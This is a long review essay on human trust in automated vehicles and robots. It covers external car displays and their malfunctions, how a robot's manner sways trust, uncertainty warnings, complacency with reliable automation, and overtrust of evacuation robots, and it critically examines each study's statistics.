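The people who saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped also waited, and said they did so because of the hand. They followed the display even though the car's motion showed that they could cross. In this case, relying on the display delayed them only a little.

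Trust in the display was high from the first trial. Among those who saw the malfunction, it fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Holländer and colleagues also cite significant differences between the groups as evidence that one malfunction severely affects people's confidence and sense of safety. But those differences are in ratings from all 12 trials, and the group that saw the malfunction gave the higher ratings. Its average confidence in the car was 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.56 in the other group. The evidence for the fall and recovery is nine people's average ratings from trial to trial, and the researchers describe their results only as an indication of a trend.

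After the experiment, seven of the nine people who had seen the malfunction said the car had behaved as they expected. They may have been thinking of the other 11 trials, or the error may not have seemed important once nothing bad came of it.

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) tested repeated malfunctions in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*. They showed 36 people videos of a car approaching across a parking lot at 15 km/h, with an artificial cyan light added to its windshield. Participants rated the display at the start, after seeing it work correctly, and after a series in which it sometimes contradicted the car's movement. Ratings rose after the correct signals and fell significantly after the malfunctions. The 17 participants aged 65 or older rated the display more favorably throughout than the 19 younger ones. Older pedestrians are more likely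 to be severely injured in a crash, so relying on a faulty display could be more dangerous for them. However, participants only watched videos and gave ratings, so the experiment does not show whether the older ones would have stepped out in front of the car more often.

### What people infer from a dark display

Once people know that a car has a display, they may also draw conclusions when it stays off. How much they should conclude depends on how often yielding cars light up. In the main trials at Leeds, the car yielded two-thirds of the time, and its display stayed off in a quarter of those cases. A car with its display off therefore had a one-in-three chance of yielding. That chance would have been zero if every yielding car had lit up. If only a tenth of them had, it would have been 64 percent, close to the two-thirds rate for all cars, and people could have learned almost nothing from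 an unlit display.

Eisele and Petzoldt (2023), in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*, tested a light on the front of the car that comes on when the car brakes, as rear brake lights do. The car can operate this light without interpreting its surroundings, and the light correctly indicates braking to everyone who sees it. Inventors patented similar devices in the 1920s.

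The researchers analyzed ratings from 48 people who watched videos of an approaching car. Each video stopped when the car was a certain distance away, and participants rated from 1 to 10 how willing they were to cross. One group saw cars with the brake light. The other group saw the same cars without the light and was not told about it. The table gives average ratings for a car that approached at 30 km/h and either started braking 32 meters away or did not brake at all.

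| Distance when video stopped | Braking, light on | Braking, no light fitted | Not braking, light off | Not braking, no light fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 15 m | 6.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 m | 6.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 m | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

At 30 meters, the braking car had traveled only two meters since it started to slow. People who were not shown the light were no more willing to cross in front of it than in front of the car that was not braking, while those who were shown the light clearly distinguished between the two. By 5 meters, both groups could tell the difference. The light was therefore most useful before people could see much change in the car's speed.

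When the car did not brake, people who knew about the light were slightly less willing to cross than people who didn't, which suggests that they took the light being off as a warning. This result is tentative. The difference was only just significant (p = .045), and the analysis appears to treat each person's two ratings of the same situation as if they came from two different people, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

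A later experiment better supports the idea. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of a car whose display signaled either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you." Participants indicated when they would start to cross and repeatedly rated their trust. Both messages helped them recognize that the car was yielding. When the car failed to yield, the dark display drew attention to the failure with both messages.

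But people repeatedly took the accurate message "I am braking" to mean that the car would yield to them. Connecting a light directly to the brakes prevents it from coming on when the car isn't braking, but it does not prevent this mistake. Participants also rated the two displays equally usable, so their ratings did not show that one was more likely to mislead them.

After a failure to yield, trust fell sharply and took some time to recover, while crossing behavior soon returned to normal. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that people were still being careful. In Leeds, by contrast, people still waited somewhat longer before stepping out in the trials after the failure, even though their trust had mostly recovered. The two experiments used different methods and kinds of failure, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

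Displays may also change how people respond to cars without them. Eisele and Petzoldt cite an earlier experiment in which observers were slower to notice that an ordinary car was braking if some of the other cars had front brake lights, apparently because they were waiting for a light. In *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles*, a higher proportion of cars with such lights could make people more or less willing to cross in front of cars without them, depending on the distance. This happened whether or not those cars were yielding. In *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Eisele (2025) found that people differed considerably in how they adapted as displays became more common.

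### Whether displays are necessary

The main argument for displays is that they help people understand a car sooner. In Leeds, when the car yielded with its band lit, participants stepped into the road earlier, reported less risk and said they understood the car better than when the band was dark. The benefit was greater when the band lit up before the car started braking. Crossing sooner saves time for both the pedestrian and the car, and it may be safer if it means people spend less time guessing.

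Tran and colleagues summarize the arguments for and against external displays in De Winter and Dodou's *External human–machine interfaces* (2022). Supporters say that people want displays, that displays can correct people's misjudgments of a car's motion, and that they can communicate more than whether to stop or go. Critics reply that pedestrians already depend mainly on motion, so they don't need displays. They add that displays compete for limited attention and may encourage people to rely on them too much.

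Given the early-light result, it is difficult to save time without the risk. A display saves the most time if it comes on before the car brakes, but at that point pedestrians cannot yet check it against the car's movement.

Braking earlier can also make it clearer what a car will do. In the front brake light experiment, people without the light were more willing to cross in front of a car that started braking 55 meters away than one that started at 32 meters. When the earlier-braking car, approaching at 30 km/h, was 30 meters away, they rated their willingness to cross at 7.1 on average, the same as people who saw the later-braking car with its light on. At 5 meters, the ratings were 6.6 and 6.8. Earlier braking therefore did about as much as the light in these cases, although the comparison is between two small groups. It would delay the car by just under three seconds, and it makes the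 car safer for people who are not looking at it. The federal transportation department (US DOT, 2022) recommended both more consistent and readable vehicle movements and displays to replace cues from drivers.

Some displays are explicitly meant to increase trust. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, a humanlike display increased trust more than one based on conventional road signals. Greater trust would be an improvement only if pedestrians had been too suspicious of the car beforehand.

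The 620 publications do not settle the question. Tran and colleagues decided against combining the results statistically because researchers had measured similarly named things in different ways and often left out the information needed to compare effects. They also note that virtual-reality experiments tend to give clear, positive results, while results from physical prototypes have been more mixed. Of the 620, 163 covered lights and 153 covered screens or panels, but only 14 dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems. Only ten concerned vehicles operating or being tested on real roads. Researchers therefore know much more about whether people like and understand a working display than about what happens when one fails.

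Tran and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask when displays are necessary, for whom and in what form. A display may help in a parking lot where nobody has a clear right of way, but may add little at a junction with traffic lights. They compare this debate to the twentieth-century debate over audible pedestrian signals for blind people. Critics feared that the signals would encourage overreliance, and even organizations representing blind people disagreed about them. The debate eventually shifted to which crossings needed the signals and how they should work.

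### Displays on the road and in regulations

The displays on real vehicles are much simpler than those on concept cars. Tran and colleagues report that Baidu and Pony.ai, which operate driverless cars in China, communicate mainly through the cars' motion and have no publicly documented external displays in wide use. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, uses colored lights and familiar turn signals. In 2020, Waymo introduced a lighted roof dome to help passengers find their car. By 2023, the dome could also show icons about crossing pedestrians and passengers getting in or out, and warn cyclists that a door was about to open.

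Rules written specifically for automated vehicles mainly concern signaling whether a car is driving itself. In the documents that Tran and colleagues examined, only Singapore had such a law in force. Its 2024 rules for trials allow the authorities to require distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is in automated mode. China had drafted a national standard for similar lamps, and SAE, an engineering standards organization, had published a recommended practice. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise lights with the same purpose.

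A light like this can warn people not to expect eye contact from whoever is in the driver's seat. It gives almost no evidence of whether the car will yield, because it stays on both when the car is stopping and when it isn't. It may also make some people less careful. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite an experiment with a status display in which some participants worried that pedestrians would trust the car too much and pay less attention.

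Older vehicle regulations also limit what manufacturers can do. The United States and Canada restrict the colors and activation patterns of exterior lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols for projections onto the road. These restrictions help prevent confusion with existing signals, but they do not establish a common signal for yielding. Tran and colleagues propose a basic set of signals that would be the same everywhere, with local additions allowed. Without a shared set, a pedestrian who has learned what a pulsing band means on one company's cars cannot assume it means the same on another's.

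## Whether a careful manner earns more trust than it should

When a car's light signals that it is yielding, pedestrians can see within a second or two whether it does, but a machine's general manner is harder to check. Experimenters can separate manner from performance by making one robot act confident but err often, and another act nervous but err rarely. If people's trust changes with a robot's manner while its performance stays the same, some of that trust has little to do with what the robot can do.

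### Smooth and shaky robots

Van den Brule (2010), in *A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, separated the two in a virtual-reality game at Radboud University Nijmegen. Participants stood across a table from a humanlike robot. A card on the table showed them one of two arm gestures, and they believed the robot saw a gesture on the other side. The participant and the robot each performed a gesture. If the gestures matched, the participant had to touch the card, and if they differed, the robot had to pick it up. In fact, the robot followed a script that included mistakes.

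The good performer got 90 percent of its trials right and the poor performer 70 percent. The smooth robot always moved fluently, while the shaky one trembled in 30 percent of trials. Each participant was assigned one of the four combinations for 60 trials, and the robot made no mistakes in the first ten. Participants then answered a trust questionnaire on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average trust of the 49 people in the analysis.

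| Manner | Poor performance | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4.29 | 5.24 |
| Shaky | 4.97 | 4.28 |

The 4.28 may be a misprint for 4.82. The thesis reports the gap between 4.28 and 5.24 as only marginally significant, but the smaller gap between 4.29 and 4.97 as significant. It also reports an average of 4.98 for the two good performers together, which fits 4.82 better.

In Van den Brule's study, robots that performed well earned significantly more trust than robots that performed poorly (4.98 compared with 4.70). A smooth manner went with higher trust in the good performer and lower trust in the poor one, but it did not raise trust overall. Van den Brule concluded that people trust a robot more when its manner fits its performance, and that a robot should therefore show uncertainty when it cannot do a task well.

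The same figures are a reason to hesitate over that advice. When both robots moved smoothly, people trusted the good one 0.95 points more than the poor one. When the good one moved smoothly and the poor one trembled, the difference was only 0.27 points. The trembling made people trust the poor performer nearly as much as the good one. They may have given it credit for seeming unsure, or just found it easier to understand. The questionnaire covered understandability and personal attachment as well as reliability, so a high score didn't necessarily mean that someone expected few mistakes.

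The effect of trembling has also proved hard to reproduce. Van den Brule and colleagues tested it again in *Do Robot Performance and Behavioral Style affect Human Trust?* (2014), using videos of an animated robot and a virtual-reality experiment. The robot's performance again affected trust. In the videos, smooth and trembling motion led to different levels of trust, but in virtual reality they did not.

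*Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a student thesis that followed up this work, tested whether the effect of manner appears in a short task and fades in a longer one. A participant and a virtual robot each picked out brown balls from a conveyor belt. The participant could correct the robot's mistakes to avoid a penalty. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions. The thesis suggests that there may be no effect, or that participants may have been too busy to notice how the robot moved.

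People who watch a short video of a robot can judge it by little except its manner, while people who work beside a robot and correct its errors can judge it by its results. That would explain the pattern, though none of these experiments tested the explanation directly.

Other research also finds that performance strongly affects trust when people can see it. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people rated their trust in a robot that loosened rusty screws. Trust averaged 6.0 after the robot succeeded every time and 2.69 after it failed every time. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) found that a robot's competence affected what people thought of it, how they felt about it and whether they delegated new tasks to it.

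Manner still affects trust in some experiments. In *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, people trusted robots that followed one or three rules of politeness more than robots that followed none. About 86 percent of answers in the live experiment agreed that the robot was trustworthy, compared with 73 percent in the video version, so meeting the robots did not make people warier. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) makes the bolder claim that people will trust a robot that pays attention to them even if the robot is wrong.

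A pleasant manner can also lead people to trust a system in ways that the manner gives no evidence for. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* distinguished trust in a robot's performance from moral trust. Making the robot's behavior more legible affected both, whereas making it more predictable affected only trust in its performance. It is hard to see how a legible reaching motion could be evidence of the robot's moral qualities.

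The reassuring results about performance depend on failures that people can see. In the card game, the good robot made about five mistakes and the poor one about fifteen, all within one session. If a robot made a mistake only once in 10,000 trials, a person who worked with it for 60 trials would have a 0.6 percent chance of seeing one. Much like someone watching a video, that person would have to judge the robot's safety mainly by its manner.

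### Defensive and aggressive driving

Passengers in an automated car feel its manner through braking, acceleration and the distance it keeps from other traffic. *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which 18 people rode in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a person. Participants experienced both a defensive and an aggressive driving style, and judged the defensive one more trustworthy.

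The researchers treat driving style as information about how well a car performs, and passengers presumably did too. But a human drove in both conditions, so the difference in trust could not have reflected a difference in how well two automated systems detect pedestrians or handle closed roads.

The passengers' preference was reasonable. A car that brakes early and keeps its distance has more time to recover from a mistake, whether a person or software is driving. But the extra time helps only with mistakes the car can recover from. If its software does not detect a cyclist at all, braking gently for everything else will not help the cyclist.

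In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, a survey of 204 people, careful and aggressive drivers both trusted careful automated cars more than aggressive ones. Aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive cars more than careful drivers did, but the two groups trusted the careful cars equally. People's trust in an aggressive car may therefore depend partly on how they drive themselves, while a careful car may appeal to nearly everybody. This broad appeal does not make a careful style better evidence of safety.

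Visible caution did not earn extra trust in *Driving Style* (2019), which used real autonomous vehicles. For 22 people, the car "peeked" as it approached junctions, as a human driver might to look for traffic. For another 21, it drove through without slowing, to give the impression that it was communicating with other vehicles and already had information showing that the way was clear. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and it rose in both over the trials. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Still, people apparently did not need to see the car look for traffic to trust it, perhaps because the second design gave them another reason to think it had information about what was coming.

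*Trust in what?* (2021) found that passengers' trust in a car also depends on the traffic situation, including how risky and difficult it seems, and on whether the car does what they expect. Slowing down can look sensible at a blind junction but like a fault on an empty road. Johansson, Ekman and colleagues, in *Capable and considerate*, add that people infer from a car's driving both how capable it is and how considerate it is of its occupants and other road users. Someone who feels a gentle stop may credit the car with both qualities, though it could easily be more considerate than capable.

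Two newer studies looked for signs of trust or unease other than ratings. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people experienced calm and dynamic driving, with and without a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. Everyone identified the style correctly when the pedestrian was there, but software that reads facial expressions did not detect when they felt unsafe. One participant objected that the researchers should not have mentioned the two styles beforehand, because this warned people that the dynamic one would be more aggressive. That is a fair complaint about this kind of experiment in general, because passengers' ratings may partly reflect the label if they know which ride is supposed to be the aggressive one.

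*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared aggressive and hesitant driving in a simulator. Both led to distrust, but people's ratings, brain activity and attention differed between the two. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that people distrust the two styles for different reasons. So trust does not simply rise with visible caution. A car that keeps a steady distance seems careful, but one that keeps stopping and starting may seem incompetent.

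These driving experiments show what passengers prefer, but not whether they trust a careful car too much. To test that, researchers would have to vary both how the car drives and how often it fails, as van den Brule did with the robot.

### Signals that vary with difficulty

If a robot always moves slowly, its slowness doesn't help people predict which task it will get wrong. In two experiments reported in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), van den Brule and colleagues had participants work with a robot that made certain gestures. For some participants, the gestures predicted that the robot would perform poorly, and for the others they predicted nothing.

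People rated the robot whose gestures predicted its mistakes as more trustworthy, more reliable and easier to understand. Those who learned the connection also began to take preventive action immediately after a gesture, which limited the damage from the mistakes. Both groups saw gestures, so the benefit came from the link between gestures and mistakes rather than from the robot sometimes looking unsure.

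An invented example shows how much that link matters. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of every 1,000 tasks. One version hesitates in every task. Another hesitates in 125 tasks chosen at random. A third also hesitates in 125 tasks, including 80 of the 100 in which it fails and 45 of the 900 in which it succeeds. Someone working with the robot steps in whenever it hesitates.

| When the robot hesitates | Failure rate after hesitation | Failure rate without hesitation | Times the person steps in | Share of failures caught |
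|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | (never occurs) | 1,000 | 100% |
| At random | 10% | 10% | 125 | 12.5% |
| Mostly before failures | 64% | 2.3% | 125 | 80% |

All three robots are equally unreliable. The person has to supervise every task with the first, and with the second, stepping in after a hesitation is no better than stepping in at random. Only the third robot's hesitation is a useful warning. It hesitates before 80 percent of its failures and 5 percent of its successes, so hesitation is 16 times as likely before a failure. For the other two robots, hesitation is equally likely before either outcome.

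This is why the two groups of studies seem to disagree. The driving experiments compare one constant manner with another. A constant manner can raise or lower people's overall trust in a machine, but it cannot make their trust follow the machine's changing chances of failure, which is part of what Lee and See mean by the specificity of trust. In terms of the lens model, a constant manner has no validity for telling a dangerous moment from a safe one, however strongly people respond to it. The 2010 card game falls between the two groups. The robot trembled in only some trials, but people rated it just once, at the end, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether they were warier in the right trials.

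If careful manufacturers tended to build gentle machines, a gentle manner might still be evidence about the machine as a whole, and passengers would have some reason to prefer a gentle one. That correlation would weaken once other manufacturers noticed that a gentle style sells and copied it.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) addressed a different kind of failure in *Expressing Robot Incapability*. If a robot just stops because a cup is too heavy for it, an onlooker may not know whether it was trying to lift the cup, push it or do something else. The researchers' planner searches for the motion that most resembles a successful attempt within the robot's physical limits. The robot then visibly tries to lift the cup but doesn't move it.

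In their user study, such motions helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it could not do it. The motions also improved people's opinion of the robot and made them more willing to work with it again. Whether that makes their trust more accurate depends on what they do next. People who keep working with the robot but lift the heavy cups themselves have learned the right lesson, while people who only feel warmer toward the robot in general have learned less. A rating of willingness to collaborate does not distinguish between the two groups.

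For automated cars, the equivalent is a display that shows the driver how uncertain the system is. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested one with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator (*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, 2013). The car drove itself through snow, and one group saw a continuous indication of how well it could cope. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less than the drivers without the display.

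Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) also used a simulator in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, with a symbol to show the automation's uncertainty. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger margin of time before a collision. They also understood the system's fallibility better, yet they rated their trust in it higher.

In both experiments, drivers responded better when the automation needed help, but their trust ratings rose in one and fell in the other. Helldin and colleagues took the lower ratings as a sign of better calibration, but the faster takeovers are stronger evidence of that. A person can reasonably rate a system higher overall if it shows when it is struggling, and still rely on it less at those moments. The simulators, displays and trust questions all differed between the experiments, so it is not clear why the ratings moved differently.

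### False alarms and misplaced reassurance

Rare failures make a warning much harder to use. Suppose the robot in the third row of the table fails only once in 10,000 tasks, but still hesitates before 80 percent of its failures and 5 percent of its successes. Its hesitation is still equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16, but only about one hesitation in 626 would come before a failure. A person who checked every time would find nothing wrong for months, and would probably stop checking.

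For half of the robot's warnings to be followed by failures, it could hesitate before only about one in 12,500 of its successful tasks, and few signals are that selective. An engineer can reduce false alarms by making the robot hesitate only when its uncertainty is very high, but then more of its failures will come without warning.

A warning that works well for familiar difficulties can leave people more exposed to failures that the software does not recognize, because they may take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. The drivers in the snow looked away from the road more when they had the uncertainty display. This did no harm in the experiment, where the display reflected the difficulty that mattered. But like a robot's hesitation, a display can show only the uncertainty that the software has registered. If the software were wrong about an object ahead but registered no uncertainty,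 a driver who had learned to look up only when the display changed would be less ready than one who had never had the display.

Manufacturers may also have a commercial reason to hide a car's difficulties. If passengers distrust hesitant driving, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a company can win trust by smoothing out the hesitation. That would be an improvement if the hesitation was a quirk of the planning software, but if it reflected real difficulty, passengers would have a more comfortable ride and one less way to notice the difficulty.

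### Telling people about limits beforehand

A company can describe a system's limits before people start to use it, instead of signaling difficulty moment by moment. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this with 418 people in Britain, who each judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Before starting, one group received little information and saw no examples. Of three other groups, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

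Average trust in the individual predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher in the group that learned about this weakness (0.73) than in the group that received little information (0.67). Openness about the flaw may have made the system seem more honest, or the extra examples may have made it more familiar. A better comparison is the group that saw the same kinds of example but did not hear about the flaw. Its trust was only about 0.02 lower, which was not a significant difference, so the experiment does not show that the disclosure itself raised or lowered trust.

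The cases people saw mattered more to how well their trust was calibrated than the introductory information they received. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's trust and several benchmarks of the AI's performance. For trust in individual predictions, the particular set of 15 cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in that distance, on average, and the introductory information explained about an additional 3 percent. Trust fell very slightly over the 15 cases, but there was no sign that it became better calibrated with practice.

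The participants also saw a reliability score with each prediction, which was low when the image was unlike those on which the researchers had trained the AI. In one example, the AI gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, so a careful reader should have doubted the prediction. The researchers leave the effect of such conflicts for further analysis. Until someone does that analysis, we can learn more from the experiment about general descriptions of a system's weaknesses than about warnings attached to particular predictions.

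Some remedies do not depend on people interpreting a signal correctly. The same paper cites research in which requiring people to commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance. In 15 chatbot sessions, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, tested software that estimates how much a person trusts the system and how trustworthy it is, and intervenes when the gap grows too large. The software was set up to respond to overtrust with explanations, but corrections appeared to work better in the logs, narrowing the gap in all six observed cases. That is very few cases, and the estimate of trustworthiness came from an observer's annotations during the session, so a correction could have narrowed the gap by raising that estimate without making the person more careful.

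## How trust grows while nothing goes wrong

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. People who own a car with automated steering use the same system for months or years, and nearly every trip is uneventful. This raises their trust in the system and makes them check it less.

A user who checks an AI system's work less often sees fewer of its mistakes, so the system can seem to be getting better when it isn't. Suppose it makes a minor mistake in one of every 100 tasks. A user who checks all of the first 1,000 tasks will find about ten mistakes. If they check only one in ten of the next 1,000, they will find about one.

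### Watching a reliable machine

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, followed people's trust as they ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could operate the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and the researchers introduced faults along the way. Trust fell when a fault appeared and then recovered gradually. A simplified version of their model is

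trust now = φ × previous trust + a × plant performance − b × size of fault + error

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one run to the next. Suppose φ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. After one good run, trust is still 1.2 points lower than it would have been without the fault, and after five the difference is less than 0.2 points. Pedestrians in Leeds similarly regained much of their trust soon after a car's light had misled them. In this model, an old fault eventually has almost no effect on trust, even if nobody has repaired its cause.

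Participants' use of the automatic controllers depended on more than trust. Lee and Moray suggested that people weigh their trust in a controller against their confidence in doing the job by hand. Someone who stops practicing may therefore lose confidence and rely more on a machine, even if their trust in it stays the same.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse." One form of misuse is complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely than they should. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored a set of gauges for faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability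 kept switching between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch did very well in both cases.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. People also tend to watch automation less closely when it is more reliable, and so miss more of its failures.

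Watching less closely may be reasonable. Moray later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal observer would only occasionally check a gauge that almost never shows a fault. To show that people are complacent, researchers have to compare how often they look with how often they ought to. This is a good reason not to blame the operator, but the safety problem remains. Suppose one machine fails ten times in 1,000 uses and its operator catches nine of the failures. Another fails only once in 1,000 uses, but its operator has relaxed and catches just 30 percent of failures. The first machine has one uncaught failure per 1,000 uses and the second averages 0.7, so making the machine ten times as reliable reduces uncaught failures by only 30 percent.

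### Following a robot that had lost its way

Complacency does not come only from long periods of good performance. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) expected people to become wary of a robot once they saw it fail, but found the opposite in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It guided 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment efficiently. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

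While participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

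The team then tried more blatant failures on 16 more people. In some trials, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists five people who met an immobilized robot and six who received incorrect guidance. In the incorrect guidance trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Most people still did not leave the way they had entered, and some followed the robot's directions to the dark room.

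*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen some kind of failure followed the robot or stood beside it. Those who stood beside it in the smoky hallway were in danger, but that is not quite the same as taking its advice.

Whether people in the main experiment made a mistake is also debatable. The robot pointed them to an exit, and a guide robot might have data showing that a fire has blocked the usual way out. Evacuees often head for a familiar entrance and ignore a nearer exit, which is one reason to build such robots. The dark room is a much clearer case of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

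The experiment shows that most people in this situation follow the robot, but the groups are too small to show that its earlier performance makes no difference. If most people refused to follow a robot that had made a mistake, it would be very unlikely for 13 out of 13 to follow it. But if the mistake deterred only 15 percent of people, there would still be a 12 percent chance that all 13 would follow it (0.85¹³).

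The participants may have trusted the university more than the robot. They knew they were in an experiment, and some told the researchers they had explained away the danger as part of it. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) acknowledges how hard it is to make a staged emergency convincing without putting anyone at risk. Afterward, 81 percent of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner suspects they inferred this from having followed it. Many had not noticed the exit sign, and people who see only one option have not really decided to trust it.

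*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may hand responsibility to a robot when they feel they are in real danger. Some participants said they felt safe, which is evidence against this explanation, though others may have been frightened.

Later evacuation experiments confirm that people follow robots, but they do not really test whether people ignore a robot's earlier mistakes. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit after a smoke alarm. About 95 percent of the 112 participants followed it. It is hard to rule out that people follow the robot because of the experimenters' authority. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), the experimenter introduced the robot to each person and said it would guide them,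 which amounts to a recommendation.

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by testing passersby who had not met the experimenters. A robot waited outside locked Harvard dormitories and asked people to let it in. When the robot was plain, only three of 16 people who were alone did so. When it carried cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 let it in. Of the 15 individuals and groups who said it might be a bomb, 13 helped it anyway. So people can overtrust a robot without an experimenter's recommendation, though they don't obey just any robot. Their trust depended on a label that anyone could have put on it, and some of the evacuees in the earlier experiment had also mentioned the robot's lit-up sign as a reason for following it.

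In online simulations, an earlier mistake does make people less likely to follow a robot. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner put 480 people through a virtual office evacuation, about 60 per condition. A robot first guided them to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure eight around an office. In the emergency, either that robot led them toward an exit or a series of stationary robots pointed the way. In some versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction.

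| Guidance in the emergency | Earlier mistake | Followed robot, no crowd | Followed robot, crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads the way | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point | No | 27% | 2% |
| Stationary robots point | Yes | 19% | 3% |

A robot's bad record seems to matter more when people can see an alternative to following it. With no crowd present, the mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size. When people could follow a crowd instead, the reduction was 33 points. This may partly explain the result in the real building, where the smoke-filled hallway had a brightly lit robot, no crowd, and an exit sign that few people noticed.

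The robot also regained people's trust easily after making an error. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, reports that 44 percent of people followed it against the crowd when it said it knew the closest exit, although both exits were equally far away. Only 12 percent did so when it gave no message.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality test to address the objection that participants follow a robot because they think they are supposed to. The robot tells participants they may leave it and go anywhere, and gives them time to explore on their own. Later it makes two obvious navigation errors, and during a simulated shooting it tries to lead them away from nearby exits. A comparison group sees the robot switch itself off, which shows what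 people would do without its advice. The original evacuation experiment had no such group.

### Learning about a risk by experience

People in the evacuation experiment ignored a failure they had seen, but when failures are rare, most people have never seen one. Psychologists have studied how this lack of experience affects decisions by comparing people who read about a risk with people who learn about it through repeated trials.

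In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave people pairs of gambles to choose between. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other group saw only two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The risky option was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. It was chosen by 36 percent of those who read the description and 72 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

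People typically stopped after about 15 draws, seven or eight from each button. Seven draws from the gamble leave a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss, so it would have looked completely harmless to nearly half of these people.

The same thing happens with a machine that rarely fails, even after much more use. Suppose it fails on average once in every 1,000 uses, and that failures are independent. The chance of no failures in 200 uses is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The table shows what to expect if 1,000 people each use the machine 200 times.

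| Failures a person sees | Number of people | Failure rate in that person's experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | Zero |
| One | 164 | 1 in 200, five times the true rate |
| Two or more | 17 | At least 1 in 100, ten times the true rate |

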